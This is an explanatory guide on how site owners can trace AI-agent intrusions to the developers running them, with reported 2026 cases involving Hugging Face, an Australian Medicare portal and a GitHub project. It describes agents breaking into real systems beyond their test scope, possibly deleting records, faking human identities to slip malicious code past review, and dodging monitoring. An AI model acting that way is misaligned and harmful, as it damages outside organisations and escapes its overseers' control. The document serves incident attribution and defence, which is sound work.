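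An investigator can't tell why records are missing just from their absence. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times that the agents might have been covering their tracks. But Yeni Şafak reported that the company couldn't tell whether the agents had meant to hide anything or were only working within the limits of a test. A person may also delete evidence for an ordinary reason. DSEWiki's operator, for example, spent hours cleaning up after the agents.

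These gaps also affect which sites investigators find. A search months later can turn up a wiki with a public history, but probably not a site that keeps its logs private or deletes them after a week. The known sites may therefore overrepresent those with good public records. Site owners can help by saving the affected pages and server logs, with their original timestamps, before removing anything.

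## Getting confirmation from the developer

A site owner who has saved the affected pages and logs can send the relevant parts to a developer and ask whether the agent was its own. The developer may have a record of everything the agent read and wrote, so it can sometimes settle in a day a question that outsiders could argue about for months. But a developer can also have the right records without realizing what they mean. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

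### What to send

A request that says only "Your bot attacked us in June" gives a developer almost nothing to search for. A useful request includes details like these (the examples are invented).

| Detail | Example | What the developer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | 18 June 2026, 18:32:07 UTC | Sessions and connections active at that second |
| Visitor's address and port | 198.51.100.23, port 51844 | The machine that opened the connection |
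| Full request headers | User-agent string, signature, forwarding headers | The product or service that sent the request |
| Account names | DataHelperJun4 | Names that an agent chose during a session |
| Exact strings | A message, search term or file name | Text that went into or came out of the model |

The port is a number used to distinguish connections from the same address. Hundreds of machines in a data centre may share one address, so the developer may need the port to find the right machine. Many web servers don't log the port unless the owner changes a setting.

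If a request leaves out the time zone, the developer may search the wrong day's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. That was 11 a.m. to noon on 18 June in San Francisco, so a search of OpenAI's records for 19 June, California time, would have missed it. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using UTC to date the roughly 17,600 attacker actions it recovered, which ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

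The owner should send copies and keep the originals. If the agent stole a password or access key, the owner should cancel it before telling anyone else what it was. The owner can also test the developer's answer by holding back one detail, such as the name of a file that the agent created. A developer that can supply the name has almost certainly found the right session.

Sorting the logs may be difficult. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

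### How a developer finds a match

A developer can search three kinds of records:

1. Network records show which of its machines connected to the site at the stated time.
2. Session records show whether a model read or wrote the exact strings, and which customer account or internal run the session belonged to.
3. For an internal agent, training and evaluation records show the task, the model and which safeguards were on.

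The developer should be able to trace a customer's session to an account, but it may refuse to name the account holder. It can still tell the site owner whether the agent was internal or a customer's without identifying anyone.

The Hugging Face case shows how a match can work, although OpenAI started from its own systems rather than a victim's request. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, and then to an account on an outside storage service where agents had left files.

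On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company about cancelling them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It also told OpenAI that in its own investigation it had found the same storage account and the hostname of a software server that OpenAI ran.

The credentials alone could have matched by coincidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The hostname and the storage account were much less likely to match by coincidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to use either. The two companies had separately recorded all three as exact strings, so comparing them required no judgement about style or behaviour.

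Before that exchange, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still didn't know which model had attacked it. It suggested that the attacker was either a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or an open model that had none. The agents were running inside OpenAI, mostly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Even a detailed record of an attack can leave the operator unknown until somebody compares it with the operator's records.

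### What an answer is worth

Suppose that before asking the developer, a site owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is the developer's. With these invented rates for each reply, the developer's answer would change that chance as follows.

| Reply | If the agent was the developer's | If it was not | Chance afterwards that it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| Denial | 10% | 69% | 13% |
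| No answer | 40% | 30% | 57% |

A developer's confirmation is strong evidence because the developer has the best records and usually has something to lose by admitting responsibility. Its main weakness is that it may not specify which sites it covers. In September, OpenAI said it had identified activity on "several Australian government websites and services", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* named three other agencies whose systems might have been affected, but nobody had confirmed those cases at the time. A site owner should ask for a confirmation that names the site and the date.

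A developer's denial is only as reliable as the search the developer did before answering. On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was at risk. If Hugging Face had asked that day whether the attacker was OpenAI's, OpenAI could have said no in good faith and been wrong.

The site owner should ask which records the developer searched, for what dates, and whether those records included training and testing. A reply that staff "found no evidence" is much more convincing if they searched every session for an exact string than if they looked only at customer accounts.

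A developer's silence, like OpenAI's refusal to answer on the day the wiki report came out, is weak evidence. It is more suspicious if the company normally answers such requests quickly and the request was specific enough to check.

### Whether the FBI knew before OpenAI

Reuters reported in July 2026 that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until after somebody had alerted the FBI. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The FBI declined to comment. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

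The companies' own accounts support the order of events:

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Both companies |
| 16 | Hugging Face says it has reported the attack to law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI |
| 19 | OpenAI receives an alert but sees no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
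| 20 | The two companies match their evidence | OpenAI |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | OpenAI |

Law enforcement had therefore heard about the attack at least four days before OpenAI says it found evidence that its agents were involved. Hugging Face mentioned only "law enforcement agencies", so the claim that the FBI was one of them comes from Reuters' sources. It is plausible, since a US company would naturally report a break-in to the FBI.

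The claim is misleading if it suggests that the FBI led OpenAI to the answer. In *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, a post on Security Affairs, Paganini (2026) summarised Reuters' story as saying that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement". Readers could easily take this to mean that the FBI identified the agent for OpenAI. OpenAI instead described an internal alert followed by a conversation with Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

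The accounts disagree on smaller points. Reuters' sources said OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, a day or two before the date given in OpenAI's report. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, put the companies' first communication at around 20 July. OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July, and Willison's timeline dates it to 16 July. Wolf may not have counted an ordinary customer's query. None of these dates puts OpenAI's discovery before Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

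OpenAI staff had correctly identified the agents before the attack on Hugging Face began, but they did not foresee what the agents would do next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity behind it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

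Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked users' accounts and probed Hugging Face since May. OpenAI's August report describes some activity from May, including the use of six exposed user tokens. OpenAI attributes that activity to an unrelated research workload and says it has no evidence connecting it with the July attack. An investigator who found the May activity and the July attack in a log could attribute both to OpenAI without treating them as one incident.

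### How Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion

In the Australian case, OpenAI recognised its agent before the victim knew of any intrusion. OpenAI had given the agent a question about medical spending in an internal test. The agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found the activity about eight weeks later while reviewing old training and evaluation runs.

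| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
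| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the email |
| 24 September | The government makes the intrusion public |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's summary of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The roughly 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email added much more to the delay than the 36 hours the email sat unread. OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

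Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken warning would have wasted an agency's time and might have blamed OpenAI for another operator's attack. But other attackers could presumably have exploited the portal's flaw throughout those 30 days. Late notice also makes a developer's account harder to check. By the time the email arrived, the intrusion was 83 days old, and a site that deletes its logs after a month or two would have had no logs left to compare with OpenAI's records.

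The email did contain details that Services Australia could test. OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of program files, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. A trace of that file at the right time would have independently supported OpenAI's account. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That was harder to confirm, because access that neither side had logged would leave no trace.

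The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. If OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old runs, Services Australia might never have learned of the intrusion.

### When another organisation runs the developer's model

Other developers have disclosed similar intrusions. Anthropic described four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. To the company affected, such an intrusion would look like an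 ordinary criminal attack, and a model that treated the company's systems as simulated would have no reason to explain what it was doing.

In those cases, the developer was at least the right company to ask. A counterexample comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 cybersecurity tests on seven models with their usual safeguards removed. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of the tests. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

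In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created several false human identities, and one of them claimed to have reviewed the code and found it safe. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

The British government had set the task and was running the agent, but the maintainer could have misidentified the operator at several points. The accounts appeared to belong to different people, and someone who realised that an agent was behind them and recognised its writing as Claude's might then have blamed Anthropic.

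Anthropic could not give a full account alone either. Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* quotes the company as saying that it was working with the institute to gather more details. The institute had the test records and notified GitHub, which then removed what the agent had left behind and told the affected users.

The site owner should therefore ask the developer both whether its model was responsible and whether the developer or somebody else was running it. The site owner should also send the times of individual actions, not just an account name. One of the institute's agents left public messages explaining how others could reuse its accounts. Later agents reused them, so a single account name could match several sessions.

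### Who recognised the agents first

| Case | Who first identified the operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Matching credentials, hostname and storage account |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Its review of past runs |
| German wiki | Probably OpenAI in June; outside researchers independently by September | OpenAI's evidence is unknown; the researchers had posts and server logs |
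| Wikimedia's sites | Wikimedia, though only after OpenAI had acknowledged similar activity elsewhere | Its own investigation |
| GitHub project | The UK institute | It was running the tests |

People could notice an agent without identifying its operator. Hugging Face stopped an attack without knowing who was behind it, the wiki's moderator deleted posts for weeks, and the GitHub maintainer rejected the code. Outsiders confidently attributed activity to an operator without the operator's help only when agents had left thousands of public messages or investigators could compare new activity with a confirmed case.

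This comparison can't show how often developers recognise their own agents, because a case that neither side noticed would not be in the table. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them publicly. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives the example of an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

### Gaps in developers' records

A developer may be unable to tell its own agents apart. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its internal software server. An entry in that server's log could therefore show that one of OpenAI's agents had connected, but not which test the agent belonged to. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI ran many fast-moving tests at once, which made them hard for staff to follow.

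Monitoring may also miss some agents. According to CNA, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring.

The volume of old records is also an obstacle. OpenAI's review involved 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and AI selected the material for people to examine, according to its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A broad review like this looks for anything suspicious and will miss conduct that the AI doesn't flag. Searching for one exact string from a site owner's log is far easier and less likely to fail.

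The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry its review was going back to November 2025. One of the six cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026 dates from October 2025, so the problem began before the period under review. If OpenAI found nothing for a site that agents had visited in September 2025, that would mean little unless staff had searched that month separately.

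### Incentives and reasons for saying little

Even a developer with complete records has reasons to keep quiet. At the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing. An admission can also bring legal trouble. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime.

Developers sometimes disclose incidents despite these incentives. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion that nobody there had detected, six days after outside researchers published their report on the German wiki. Volunteers were already searching other sites for OpenAI's agents, so the company may have expected the intrusion to come out anyway. We can't tell from the timing whether it would have sent the email without that pressure.

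OpenAI said it had not announced the wiki activity because it did not consider this a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before. According to SiliconANGLE, the earlier reports concerned OpenAI's internal coding agents and the safety notes for GPT-5.6. Those reports might satisfy a researcher who wants to know how models misbehave, but they don't help a site owner who needs to know whose agents were on their site.

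OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. If they decline, it publishes a general description of what it found. An organisation may have good reason to stay anonymous while it repairs a flaw, but other site owners cannot compare their logs with an unnamed case.

Lehane pointed out that some governments prefer a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. A developer could satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came close to accepting this at the Australian inquiry on 6 October, when he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Nine days later, Lehane said OpenAI contacts an organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has found something. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a company with only partial information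 will often not be confident.

### OpenAI's framework and the legal duties

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026. According to ITPro, it admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks.

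| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, for example because OpenAI may have to notify a third party | None |

The cases that matter most to site owners have no target timeframe. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complex cases take longer to understand, but OpenAI could set a deadline for warning the victim without promising to finish its investigation by then.

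The framework is voluntary. OpenAI said its first six reports were an initial set that did not cover every known case and should not be used to judge how often models misbehave. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In its later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop practical rules for how developers and governments disclose such incidents. By mid-October it still had no general deadline for telling the organisations its agents had affected.

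Some reporting rules have deadlines, but they may not cover a given case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm. The Next Web argues that the German wiki case fits neither category cleanly, because agents filling an old wiki with messages may not have breached its security or seriously harmed anyone. A report to a regulator also may not reach the site's owner.

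Australia and Singapore have pressed for faster notice. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Singapore has asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline.

### Wikimedia's demand for identifiable agents

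All these arrangements start after an agent has acted, and they leave the site owner dependent on somebody else's records. The Wikimedia Foundation had to investigate OpenAI's agents on its own servers and complained about the effort attribution took. The foundation's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, said in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits* that non-profit site owners should, at a minimum, be able to "easily identify" AI companies' systems.

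Companies could largely meet this demand now for agents that use the web with their developer's permission, by signing every request and using a separate key for internal agents. Wikimedia could then block, limit or report an internal agent without a long investigation.

Signing would help less with the agents that caused the worst incidents of 2026. At Hugging Face, the agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI had not intended, so their requests might not have passed through the software that signs approved ones. The UK institute's agents did have permission to use the internet, but the GitHub maintainer who saw their false names would not have learned of a signature on their web requests unless GitHub had checked it and passed the information on.
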